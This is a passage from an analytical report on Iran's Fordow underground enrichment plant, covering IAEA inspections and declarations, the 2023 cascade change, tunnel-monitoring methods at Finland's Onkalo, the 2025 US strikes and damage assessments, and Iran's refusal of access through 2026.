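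This comparison is limited because seven of the eight sites are in one country and the IAEA played no part in the visits to the eighth. Since the agreement the IAEA enforces has no rule about depth, the agency's record is also not evidence that a deep plant is no more dangerous than a shallow one. At Kumchang-ri, the United States did treat a large excavation as grounds for suspicion, but it needed people inside the tunnels to find out that they were empty.

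## Whether inspectors can verify a plant inside a mountain

IAEA inspectors visited Fordow from October 2009 until June 2025, while Iran finished the plant, ran it, emptied one wing under the 2015 deal and then expanded it again. That makes Fordow a much better test than Kumchang-ri of whether inspectors can verify a declared underground site. Inspectors have to check that the halls they are shown match the state's declaration and that the mountain contains no others. At Fordow, the IAEA checked the declared halls well but had few ways to rule out undeclared ones.

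### The visit of October 2009

Inspectors first visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October 2009, when it was nearly built but had no centrifuges or connected pipes, so the layout was easy to see. According to the IAEA, they confirmed that the halls matched Iran's design information and assessed the capacity of each system. They also recorded a utilities building with transformers and water chillers, which gives a rough check on how many centrifuges a plant can run.

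Nothing in the IAEA's account suggests that the mountain made the inspectors' work harder. By mid-February 2010 they had visited Fordow five times to check its design and had taken samples on three of those visits. In October 2009 they found depleted uranium on two second-hand tanks. The particles resembled ones from Natanz, which supports Iran's explanation of where the tanks came from. The sampling was therefore sensitive enough to detect traces on used equipment in a plant that had never processed uranium.

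The inspectors could not establish from the visit what Iran would later do with the plant. Iran told them that it planned to install only its first-generation centrifuges but could reconfigure the halls for more advanced ones if it decided to.

### A purpose that kept changing

Iran revised Fordow's stated purpose several times by sending the IAEA new versions of the design questionnaire.

| Date of questionnaire | Stated purpose |
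|---|---|
| October 2009 | Enrichment up to 5%, in sixteen cascades |
| September 2010 | Enrichment up to 5% in twelve cascades, research in the other four |
| June 2011 | Enrichment up to 20%, and research |
| November 2022 | Enrichment up to 60% in two cascades, and up to 5% or 20% in the others |

Iran dropped its plan to enrich uranium to 5% at Fordow before it had enriched any there. The IAEA reported that samples taken up to April 2011 showed no enriched uranium, and that the first cylinder of low-enriched uranium arrived that October. Iran began enriching uranium at the plant in December 2011, to nearly 20%.

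In November 2010, the IAEA asked Iran to explain the plant's new purpose and layout, and asked again about its original purpose. According to the IAEA, Iran replied that the agency should treat its statements about the plant's purpose and history "as a fact". Iran had changed the stated purpose less than two months before this reply, and changed it again seven months after.

Iran can revise a declaration without violating its safeguards agreement, because Article 45 lets it modify a plant if it tells the IAEA early enough for the agency to adjust its inspections. In 2011 inspectors were still confirming that construction matched the latest questionnaire. But a questionnaire describes only what a state currently plans, so inspectors could confirm one version after another while Fordow went from a plant for reactor fuel to one making uranium just short of weapons-grade. Their 2009 finding that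 construction matched the questionnaire was good evidence about the pipes and the number of cascades, but weak evidence about how far Iran would eventually enrich.

A declaration that the state can revise at will is still useful if the state does so early. In 2011 the IAEA had about six months between the new questionnaire and the first 20% enrichment at Fordow. In November 2022 it had about a day, since Iran declared the plan for 60% on 20 November and the agency counts production from 21 November.

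Iran had given equally little notice at a plant above ground. In February 2010 it told the IAEA that it would start enriching to 20% at the pilot plant at Natanz. The agency asked it to wait until extra safeguards were ready, but inspectors who arrived on 10 February learned that Iran had started the previous evening. The short notice reflected how Iran treated Article 45, not whether the plant was underground.

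### Daily access under the 2015 deal

Inspectors had their best access to Fordow under the 2015 deal, when there was least to inspect because the deal barred enrichment and nuclear material there for 15 years. *Nuclear-related commitments*, the deal's annex as published by the European Union's diplomatic service, also required Iran to admit inspectors daily if the IAEA asked. They were to confirm that Iran was only making stable isotopes and had no undeclared nuclear material or activities there. The IAEA would first measure how much uranium earlier enrichment had left in the plant, so that it would not mistake old traces for new enrichment.

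Iran accepted the same daily access at Natanz as at Fordow, including at the pilot plant above ground. So the negotiators did not think that checking the plant inside the mountain required more frequent visits, although they allowed Iran to do much less there. Daily access to both sites continued from an earlier interim arrangement (IAEA, 2016). The deal also let the IAEA use electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment continuously, and raised the number of inspectors approved for Iran to between 130 and 150.

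This access ended in stages after the United States left the deal. Iran began cutting back its commitments in May 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that inspectors still had regular access to Fordow under the safeguards agreement but could no longer ask to come every day. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed the monitoring equipment it had installed for the deal, including 27 cameras.

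The most serious loss of monitoring was outside Fordow, where the agency could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making. The agency warned that even if Iran returned to the deal, it could not rule out that Iran had made significantly more than inspectors had seen. Inspectors could still count the machines in Fordow's declared halls, but they could not tell whether Iran had spare ones to install elsewhere.

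### The undeclared change of January 2023

Fordow's 60% uranium came from two cascades, each with 166 centrifuges of a newer type, the IR-6. Iran had declared that it would run them as a connected pair, with the 60% product coming out of one cascade. The other had modified sub-headers (the branch pipes that link centrifuges to the main lines), which made it easier for Iran to change how that cascade operated.

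Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. By Iran's own account, the operators switched the connections later that day so that the 60% product came from the easily modified cascade. Iran did not tell the IAEA beforehand. The inspectors returned unannounced on 21 January and found the cascades connected in a substantially different way.

The IAEA wrote to Iran two days later that this was inconsistent with Article 45. The IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023), issued on 1 February, told member states that the change undermined the agency's ability to adjust its safeguards at the plant. The head of the AEOI called the report "incorrect" and said that an inspector had made a mistake, according to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts. But Iran had confirmed the switch and given its date, and it then revised the plant's design information to match.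 Neither would have been necessary if the inspector had misread the pipes. (The IAEA's reports date the revision to both 25 January and 25 February, so there may have been two.)

#### Particles at 83.7%

On 22 January, the day after they found the change, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where operators sample the enriched product. The samples contained particles enriched up to 83.7%, not far below weapons-grade and well above the 60% Iran had declared.

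Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started 60% production in November, or when operators replaced a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible, because centrifuges separate a gas further when less of it flows through them, so the enrichment level can rise briefly if the feed is interrupted.

The IAEA then tested the cylinder that had been collecting Fordow's 60% product since November and found no enrichment above 60%. Iran also supplied operating data at several meetings in February and March. On 30 March the agency told Iran that this information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. The IAEA (2023) also reported finding no indication that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%.

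"Not inconsistent" means only that the evidence did not contradict Iran, not that the IAEA had established what happened. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) complained that the agency gave no details of its findings. The cylinder test is the best evidence for Iran's account, because the inspectors took the sample themselves. Given the result, Fordow is unlikely to have been producing 84% uranium in quantity, unless Iran had collected the material in a different cylinder. To rule that out, the IAEA needed the plant's annual stocktaking, which inspectors carried out in late April and early May.

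Iran also agreed on 23 February to a further increase in the frequency and intensity of inspections at Fordow. The IAEA had already stepped them up after Iran began enriching uranium to 60% there in November.

### How quickly cheating would show

The IAEA took much longer to answer some questions about the episode than others.

| Question | Time after the switch on 16 January |
|---|---|
| Had Iran changed the connections? | 5 days |
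| Had the plant produced any uranium enriched well above 60%? | At most 35 days |
| Was the uranium in the product cylinder above 60%? | At most 43 days |
| Did Iran's explanation fit the data? | 73 days |
| Was any declared uranium missing? | More than four months |

Five days was fast enough in this case. Between late November and mid-February, the two cascades made 18.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%. At that rate, they made about 0.8 kilograms of uranium in five days, excluding the fluorine. A bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Even if Iran had used those days to enrich further, it would have had only a small fraction of that.

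The IAEA concluded that the events "clearly indicate" its ability to detect and report such changes in time. That is a fair conclusion about the piping, but Iran didn't make detection difficult, since it left the new connections in place and let the inspectors in. A government that had decided to build a bomb might turn inspectors away at the entrance, and they would then know that something was wrong but not how far the work had progressed.

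The timing of the switch is also worrying, whatever the reason for it. It came within hours of an inspection. A government trying to cheat would start just after an inspection, because it would probably have the longest time before the next one. Unannounced inspections help because the operators can't be sure how long they have. At Fordow, inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice or less.

#### The shrinking margin, 2023–2025

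The five days left less margin as Iran's stock grew. By mid-May 2023 Fordow had produced 42.8 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, which contained about 29 kilograms of uranium. That held about three-quarters as much U-235 as 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In December 2024 Iran began feeding Fordow's 60% cascades with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%, which raised their output several times over. It also accepted another increase in inspections. The IAEA estimates that Iran's total stock of 60% uranium had reached 440.9 kilograms by June 2025.

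If a batch of uranium contains 7 atoms of U-235, a plant has to remove about 128 atoms of U-238 to take it from 5% to 60% enrichment, and only about 4 more to reach 90%. Cascades fed with 60% uranium could therefore make weapons-grade material much faster than they had made the 60% material. With a few days between visits, inspectors had plenty of time to detect this in January 2023 but much less in June 2025.

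The accounting was still working, and inspectors had verified nearly all of the 60% stock by the time of the attacks. Their margin had shrunk because Iran held more highly enriched uranium, and the same would have happened if the centrifuges had been in a warehouse.

### Halls that nobody declares

When the IAEA reported access to "all areas of the facility", it meant the facility that Iran had described. A hidden side tunnel behind a concrete wall would not have been on Iran's drawings, and inspectors comparing the drawings with the halls might have found that everything matched.

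A hidden enrichment hall at Fordow would need uranium. If Iran took it from declared stocks, the accounts should eventually show a shortage, so uranium unknown to the IAEA would be the safest to use. The hall would also need centrifuges, which the agency lost the ability to track in 2021. Moving people and equipment through Fordow's entrances would be risky with inspectors arriving unannounced. A cheating government may therefore prefer a secret site elsewhere to a secret hall inside an inspected site. But this is a judgement about the government's preferences, and the inspections did not prove that Fordow had no hidden hall.

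The engineering drawings that Iran withheld would have helped here as well, because they might have shown tunnels that the questionnaire left out.

Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA could explain its concern about a suspected undeclared location and ask Iran for access. If the two sides couldn't settle the matter within 14 days, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to carry it out. Those 24 days are long enough to remove centrifuges but probably not to refill a large cavern, and uranium traces are hard to clean away, as Iran found at the Kalaye workshop. But the IAEA could use the procedure only if it already had a reason to suspect a particular place.

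### What Finland does at Onkalo

Safeguards specialists have worked on the problem of undeclared tunnels in a much friendlier setting, at Onkalo, a deep repository for spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto in Finland. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so the IAEA needs assurance that nobody will dig a secret passage to it. The operator digs new tunnels while filling in old ones, and inspectors can't enter a tunnel once it is filled, so they can't wait until the repository is finished and check it once.

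Inspectors map the tunnels as builders dig them. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in use since 2014. After each section is dug, inspectors scan it with a high-precision laser on a fixed stand and add the result to a three-dimensional model. On later visits, they use a mobile scanner and compare the new scan with the model to find changes since the first scan.

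A laser measures only the surfaces it can reach, so it could reveal a new opening or a moved wall but not a cavity behind solid rock. Seismic sensors can help reveal hidden cavities by detecting the digging. *Safeguards Usability of Monitoring for Safety at the Olkiluoto Repository Site* says the repository's operator, Posiva, began monitoring small tremors before underground construction started. Posiva's wider monitoring programme is mainly for safety, but inspectors could also use its data to detect undeclared digging. Okko, describing the same programme, says Finland's national safeguards already use the tremors to locate blasting. Water pressure in the surrounding rock also changes immediately if someone breaks into a water-bearing zone, while the water's temperature and chemistry change more slowly. The IAEA says seismic monitoring can detect undeclared tunnelling into the rock around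 a repository and might reduce the number of inspections needed.

Okko's claim about locating excavations covers only digging with explosives, and a machine that cuts the rock might be harder to hear. Posiva, the operator, also owns the sensors and supplies the data. Inspectors who suspected a plant's government would need their own sensors or a way to know that nobody had tampered with the readings.

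#### Could the IAEA have done this at Fordow?

The IAEA's accounts of its work at Fordow in 2009–2011 and early 2023 mention visual examination, photographs, samples and checks against the design information, and do not mention laser scanning or seismic monitoring. The accounts are summaries and may leave out some techniques, but the IAEA first visited Fordow five years before laser scanning began at Onkalo.

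By 2009 it was also too late to use the full Finnish method, because much of the tunnelling had happened before any inspector arrived. The IAEA could have scanned the existing halls and placed sensors in the rock to detect new openings or blasting, but neither would have shown whether Iran had already dug and sealed another hall. Inspectors can use geophysical surveys to search for cavities afterwards, but this is harder than recording each tunnel as it is dug.

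Early notice therefore matters more at an underground site than at one on the surface. Inspectors who hear late about a surface plant can usually still walk around the building and see where it ends, but their best chance to learn what is inside a mountain is to watch the excavation. If Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow in the second half of 2007, when it says it chose the site, inspectors could have watched the later excavation. They would still have missed the digging of the older tunnels. If those were general-purpose shelters, as Iran says, even Modified Code 3.1 did not require Iran to report them.

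Iran would also have had a serious reason to refuse a laser survey, because an exact three-dimensional model of the tunnels would be as useful for planning to bomb Fordow as for inspecting it.

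## Whether depth protects a site from enforcement: the 2025 strikes

Iran built Fordow, its backup enrichment plant, inside a mountain so that enrichment could continue after an air attack. Israel's warnings about a "zone of immunity" were based on the same assumption, that bombs could not stop a plant so well protected. The assumption was first tested in June 2025, when the United States bombed Fordow. No inspector has been inside since, so assessments of the result still rely partly on inference.

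### From 13 to 24 June

IAEA inspectors last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025. The plant was then producing uranium enriched up to 5%, 20% and 60%. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it intended to replace the older centrifuges in six of the plant's cascades with IR-6 machines.

Israel began its attack on 13 June. At Natanz it destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot enrichment plant, along with an electrical substation, the main power supply building and the backup generators. Three days later Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, reported no sign of a physical attack on the underground halls at Natanz, although the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. He also said the agency had seen no damage at Fordow.

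By 19 June the IAEA had found signs of direct hits on the underground part of the pilot plant at Natanz. That week the agency's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) listed damage at Arak, Isfahan, Natanz and Tehran, but not at Fordow. If Israel had attacked Fordow by then, it had left no damage that the agency could see.

The United States joined the war on 22 June. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the lead B-2 stealth bomber dropped two GBU-57 penetrating bombs on Fordow at about 2:10 a.m. local time, and that American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan within 25 minutes. Seven B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s in all, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*. The United States had never used the bomb in combat before. A submarine also fired more than two dozen cruise missiles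 at Isfahan.

An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that 12 of the 14 bombs fell on Fordow and two on Natanz (carried by PBS News as *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*). Caine said the bombers aimed at two ventilation shafts at Fordow. Iran had put concrete caps on the shafts a few days earlier, evidently because it expected such an attack.

On 23 June Israel said it had bombed the access routes to Fordow. That would make it harder for Iran to get back into the plant, but would not damage the halls. The fighting stopped the next day.

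### What Fordow's depth cost the attackers

Published estimates usually put Fordow 80 to 90 metres underground. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) gives "some 300 feet", or about 91 metres. The difference may be only rounding. Any single figure is a simplification, since the amount of rock above a hall changes with the slope of the mountain.

Fordow's depth limited who could attack it. The United States was believed to be the only country able to hit the plant effectively, according to the Long War Journal's *US strike inflicts “severe damage and destruction” on 3 Iranian nuclear facilities* (2025). Even the United States needed more than 15 years, by Caine's account, to study the site and then develop and test the weapon. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (2025) traces the effort to two officers in 2009 at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency,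 which specialises in underground targets.

Fordow's depth also gave Iran some time. Israel wrecked the surface plant at Natanz on the first day of the war, but Fordow stood undamaged for nine days, until the United States decided to take part. Iran used some of that time to cap the shafts, and could have used it to move equipment or uranium. Israel may have held back partly because it expected the Americans to join, so the delay doesn't reliably show what Israeli bombs could do. But Israel did reach the shallower halls at Natanz, which suggests that depth was a large part of the reason Fordow went undamaged for so long.

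### The damage assessments

President Trump announced on the night of the attack that it had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Caine's initial assessment was that all three sites had suffered "extremely severe damage and destruction", and he never repeated the word "obliterated". On 26 June he told reporters that assessing the damage was a job for the intelligence agencies, not the military, according to Good Morning America's *Hegseth calls Trump-directed Iran strikes resounding success* (2025).

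In Good Morning America's *Trump admin launches full-court press* (2025), Caine makes the narrower claim that the crews released the bombs correctly and that the bombs reached their aim points and exploded. He cites intelligence and the pilots of the following aircraft, who saw a very bright explosion. This is good evidence that the weapons worked, but it isn't evidence about the condition of the centrifuges, because no one he cites had seen inside the halls.

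On 22 June, Grossi said that nobody could determine the damage inside Fordow's halls with certainty (IAEA, *Update on Developments in Iran (5)*, 2025). A day later he told the IAEA's board that he expected "very significant damage" because the bombs carried a large explosive charge and centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration (IAEA statement, 2025).

The table sets these assessments beside the others that governments and analysts made in 2025.

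| Author and date | Damage | Delay to the programme | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caine, 22 June | "Extremely severe" at all three sites | Not given | First military assessment | Initial only |
| IAEA, 23 June | "Very significant" damage expected at Fordow | Not given | Craters, size of the bombs, fragility of centrifuges | An expectation, not a finding |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked 24 June | Sites damaged but not destroyed | A few months | Early intelligence | Low, according to US officials |
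| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June | Fordow inoperable | Many years | Not published | No caveats |
| Iran's foreign minister, after the ceasefire | "Significant and serious" | Not given | Iran's own information, unpublished | No details to check |
| US Defense Department, July | Severe | About two years | Intelligence, unpublished | Final damage assessment still unfinished in August |
| Institute for Science and International Security, November | Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan "largely destroyed" | "Significantly set back", no figure | Commercial satellite images | "Likely" for Fordow's interior |

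The agreement about Fordow is weaker evidence than it looks, because several later statements rely on a single inference made the day after the attack. In September 2025 the IAEA repeated its phrase about very significant damage and attributed it to satellite images, but its footnote cites Grossi's statement of 23 June, in which he reasoned mainly from the bombs and the fragility of centrifuges. In November the Institute for Science and International Security quoted the September report as agreeing with its own view.

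The inference is still sensible, and Iran has said much the same. An early Iranian claim that the damage was "quite superficial" did not last. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials now say the country has stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. These statements aren't conclusive, because a government that fears another attack has a reason to exaggerate its losses. But Iran, the United States, Israel and the IAEA have very different interests, and none of them now claims that Fordow was only lightly damaged.

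### Why satellite images can't settle it

Analysts have better images of Natanz than of Fordow for judging whether the bombs reached the underground halls. The Institute for Science and International Security laid a photograph of the Natanz halls under construction over one taken after the attack. The hole made by the American bombs is directly above the hall that held the centrifuges, so the analysts think the bombs probably entered it.

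Workers dug Fordow's halls out from inside the mountain, so no such photograph exists. An image can show the craters where the bombs went in, but only somebody inside could find out whether the blast reached every cascade, whether a collapsed ceiling crushed machines, or whether centrifuges at the far end could run again once Iran restored the air and power.

Iran may not know the full extent of the damage either. In late July 2025 it built roads to the holes above the two shafts and set up a crane near one of them, probably to assess the damage. By 2 November it had removed the crane and filled in the holes. All the tunnel entrances were still blocked with soil, and the institute judged that nobody had gone in. If that is right, Iran's account of the damage is based on what its engineers could learn from the shafts.

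Before the war, inspectors could count the centrifuges at Fordow and measure their output. The attack probably stopped the plant, but it also ended the inspectors' access, so the United States and Israel now know less about the inside of Fordow than the IAEA could have told them on 10 June.

### How long the attack delayed Iran

The estimates of delay range from a few months to many years, and they may not all measure the same thing. Restoring Iran's industry as it was in May 2025 would mean replacing more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades at three plants. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the total nearer 22,000, according to Iran International. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb would take far fewer machines, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment work when it produced its 60% stock. Somebody who believed that the stock and a few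 spare cascades had survived could reasonably estimate that Iran would need months to make a bomb, even if rebuilding the industry would take years.

Later events don't show which estimate was right. In November 2025, five months after the attack, the institute judged that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant manner or make centrifuges in significant numbers. No public evidence since then shows that enrichment has resumed. That counts against the leaked estimate if the analysts meant that Iran would be enriching again within months, but they may have meant only that it could if it tried. Iran had good reason not to try, because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack again, as they did in February 2026.

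The damage above ground may have contributed as much to the delay as the damage at Fordow. The attacks wrecked a surface plant at Isfahan where Iran made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need. Iran also lost workshops that made centrifuges. The institute thinks the Isfahan plant will be hard to replace because it depended on imported equipment that is now under sanctions. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about nine tonnes of enriched uranium in the form of hexafluoride when the war began, so Iran wouldn't run short immediately if it can still reach that stock.

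### Where the uranium went

Trump said that Iran had removed nothing from Fordow because the material was too heavy and dangerous to move and there was too little time. Iran said that it had already evacuated uranium from Fordow and Natanz, but neither side has published evidence.

Iran had given some warning that it might move equipment or material. On 13 June its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant. Iran has since sent the IAEA no accounting reports for the bombed plants.

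The material's weight would not have made it very hard to move. Iran's entire stock of 60% enriched uranium weighed about 650 kilograms as uranium hexafluoride, not counting the containers, and only part of it was at Fordow. Trump's point about time is stronger, although Iran had nine days after the first Israeli attack.

In November 2025 the IAEA believed that Iran had not removed its enriched uranium from Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, though Iran could have moved material within those sites. Most of the uranium enriched to 60% is probably in the Isfahan tunnels, as Grossi has said, but some may remain elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) names Fordow, Pickaxe Mountain and a 2007 tunnel complex near Natanz as other places where uranium may be entombed, and criticises the IAEA's June report for giving no information about them.

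Satellites are even less useful for locating the uranium than for judging the damage. A satellite may not pass overhead while a truck is at a tunnel entrance, and a photograph of the truck wouldn't show what is in it. Satellites also can't see a container that workers carry through a tunnel. Inspectors would have to weigh and measure the uranium to establish where it is.

### Fordow since the attack, and the war of 2026

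In its report of 27 February 2026, the IAEA said it had seen activity at Fordow and Natanz in satellite images but could not confirm its purpose without access. The November photographs showed a quiet site, but Iran could have started work after they were taken. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) describes the activity at the bombed enrichment sites as "regular". The IAEA had used that word only for vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, so its report gives no reason to think that work at Fordow was constant or large-scale.

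The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. The IAEA, in its June 2026 report, names attacks at three nuclear sites in the weeks that followed:

- **Natanz.** By 3 March the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant had suffered damage. Iran reported further attacks on 12 and 21 March, and the agency saw damage to other buildings that had no nuclear role.
- **Bushehr.** Iran reported attacks on the site of its nuclear power plant three times in March and once in April. The agency saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.
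- **Khondab.** An attack on 27 March severely damaged the plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use.

The report doesn't mention a new attack on Fordow. Neither does the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, in the condensed version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency's lists are incomplete. The June report leaves out attacks on sites connected with nuclear weapons work, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. But Fordow is a declared plant that the agency was watching by satellite, and Iran reported attacks on other declared sites, so a large attack on Fordow would probably have appeared in one of the two reports.

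The decision by the United States and Israel to leave Fordow alone is weak evidence of what remains inside. They may have thought the bombs of 2025 had put the plant out of action, but earlier damage was evidently not enough to keep a site off their list. They again damaged the way into the underground plant at Natanz, although American bombs had probably gone straight into its hall. They may instead have left Fordow alone because Iran had already blocked the entrances, or because another attack would have needed more of a scarce bomb.

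In mid-November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025, according to a Reuters report published by Al-Monitor.

### Depth or dispersal

Fordow's depth made the plant harder to attack and left only the United States able to do so effectively, but it didn't put the plant beyond reach. That weakens Barak's argument about immunity, at least for a plant at Fordow's depth and an attacker with American bombers. His worry about what Israel could do alone looks well founded.

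Iran's passive defence relied on dispersal and duplication as well as burial, and the attacks of June 2025 tested all of these together:

| Site | Protection | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz pilot plant, surface part | None | Israel destroyed it on the first day |
| Natanz underground halls | Burial, at less depth than Fordow | Extensive damage, with signs of direct hits |
| Fordow | Deep inside a mountain | Very significant damage expected, interior unseen |
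| Centrifuge workshops at Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan | Dispersal, above ground | Attacks hit all three and destroyed two buildings at Karaj |
| Isfahan tunnels | Inside a mountain, apart from the enrichment plants | Missiles hit the entrances, interior unseen |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Inside a mountain, unfinished | No visible attack |

Iran spread its centrifuge workshops over three cities, but this did little to protect them because the attackers knew where they were. Spreading enrichment over Natanz and Fordow also did little, because the United States bombed both within half an hour. Fordow's depth may even have worked against it in one respect, since the United States used 12 of the strike's 14 penetrating bombs there. American news outlets reported in July 2025 that, of the three sites the United States bombed, only Fordow had been mostly destroyed.

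The uranium seems to have survived the strikes better than the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association thinks that the stock enriched to 60% probably survived. Much of it was in the Isfahan tunnels, which Iran had originally declared to the IAEA as a place to keep sensitive material and equipment in case of attack. Those tunnels were both deep and separate from the enrichment plants, so the outcome doesn't establish whether depth or separation protected the uranium.

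There is some evidence that depth helped protect the tunnels at Isfahan. According to press accounts of a closed briefing in June 2025, Caine told senators that the United States had not used its penetrating bombs there because the tunnels were too deep. If so, the largest American bomb could reach Fordow but not the Isfahan tunnels, and the damage at Fordow does not show that the United States could destroy every site inside a mountain. Even so, the Institute for Science and International Security says the damage inside the Isfahan tunnels could be severe, depending on which warheads the missiles carried.

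Burial protects a uranium stockpile better than it protects a working enrichment plant. A plant can't run without air, electricity and people going in and out. Even if every centrifuge at Fordow had survived, Iran would have to rebuild the ventilation before it could run the plant again. Stored uranium needs none of this and is still there when somebody digs out the entrance.

Dispersal probably helped Iran more when its adversaries didn't know where the equipment had gone. The IAEA, for instance, doesn't know how many spare centrifuges Iran had or where it kept them. In response to the attack, Iran had also scattered at least 19 cooling units around the grounds at Natanz by early September 2025, apparently so that another raid would not destroy them all. This is cheap compared with digging a tunnel, but it works only for equipment that Iran isn't using, and Natanz can't run while its cooling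 units are scattered around the site.

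## Whether declaring a site exposes it to attack

A government that expects an air raid has reason to resist declaring sensitive sites, because an enemy can use the declaration to find targets. Inspections may add to the danger, since inspectors also learn what is inside the buildings. Iran complained in 2010 that leaked IAEA reports endangered its nuclear sites. It now gives a similar reason for keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

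### Iran's reasons for refusing access

In November 2026, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA responded to the agency's latest report with a note. It argued that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, will inevitably learn what the agency learns, and that there is no "solid guarantee" it won't use the information for more attacks. The mission also cited President Trump's public threats and an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

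Iran's safeguards agreement gives this worry some basis. Article 5 forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns with other states, but lets it give its board specific information when safeguards work requires it. In November 2025 the board asked for regular reports on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. The IAEA made its June 2026 report public six days after issuing it. If Iran answered in full and the agency reported those answers in full, anyone could look up where the uranium was. The agency could name a site without saying which tunnel held the uranium, but Iran would have to trust it to do so.

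Iran's other reasons have less to do with targeting. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of bombed sites until it condemned the attacks. This is a political condition rather than a security measure, because a condemnation would not make a damaged tunnel safer to enter or keep an inspector's findings from reaching Washington.

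Eslami also repeated Iran's original defence of Fordow, that it builds underground to protect its plants from attack, not to hide them. He said all of Iran's nuclear facilities had been under IAEA supervision, wherever they were. That isn't true of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which no inspector has ever visited.

### From the non-compliance finding to the Cairo agreement

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran says it had warned the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, about the threat to its nuclear sites in letters sent in November 2023 and on 11 June 2025.

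The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation. Iran's mission now says that cooperation can resume once the law's conditions are met, and that Iran has never relied on the law to justify not carrying out its obligations.

That summer, Grossi proposed a way to resume inspections. Iran would send the IAEA a special report on its enriched uranium, along with updated design information for the bombed plants. The two sides would then discuss how inspectors could visit those plants, and the IAEA would take Iran's security concerns into account as long as the arrangements complied with the safeguards agreement. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August.

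On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections and notifications at all of Iran's declared sites. By mid-November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 declared facilities unaffected by the attacks. They had not visited any of the bombed ones, and Iran had not sent the report on those sites that the IAEA says Iran had agreed to provide.

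Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed its resolution asking for reports on the uranium. In a September 2026 note, Iran's mission blamed Britain, France and Germany for taking a confrontational approach that led to the resolution. But no inspector had entered any of the bombed sites in the ten weeks that the agreement lasted.

### A second war and a short-lived memorandum

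Inspections of the undamaged sites continued for another three months. By 27 February 2026, Iran had let the IAEA into 12 of the 13 at least once since the June attacks. The thirteenth was a reactor in the early stages of construction and held no nuclear material.

Meanwhile, the IAEA and Iran were arguing by letter about the bombed sites. On 29 January the IAEA warned that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. Iran replied that ending the threats "would create the necessary conditions for further cooperation". Grossi answered the next day that Article 3 of the safeguards agreement requires Iran to cooperate, and that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on an end to what he called "perceived threats".

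Those threats proved real on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. Grossi had attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. Israel's June 2025 attack also came during negotiations, so Iran can fairly say that neither negotiating nor admitting inspectors protected its sites.

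| Period | Access to sites bombed in June 2025 | Access to other declared facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | None | None |
| Late August to mid-November 2025 | None | Seven of 13 |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | None | Five more, making 12 of 13 |
| 28 February to mid-November 2026 | None | Bushehr only |

The IAEA stopped inspecting again when the second war began, and returned to Bushehr on 1 June. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed an interim memorandum that deferred the decision on Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as one option.

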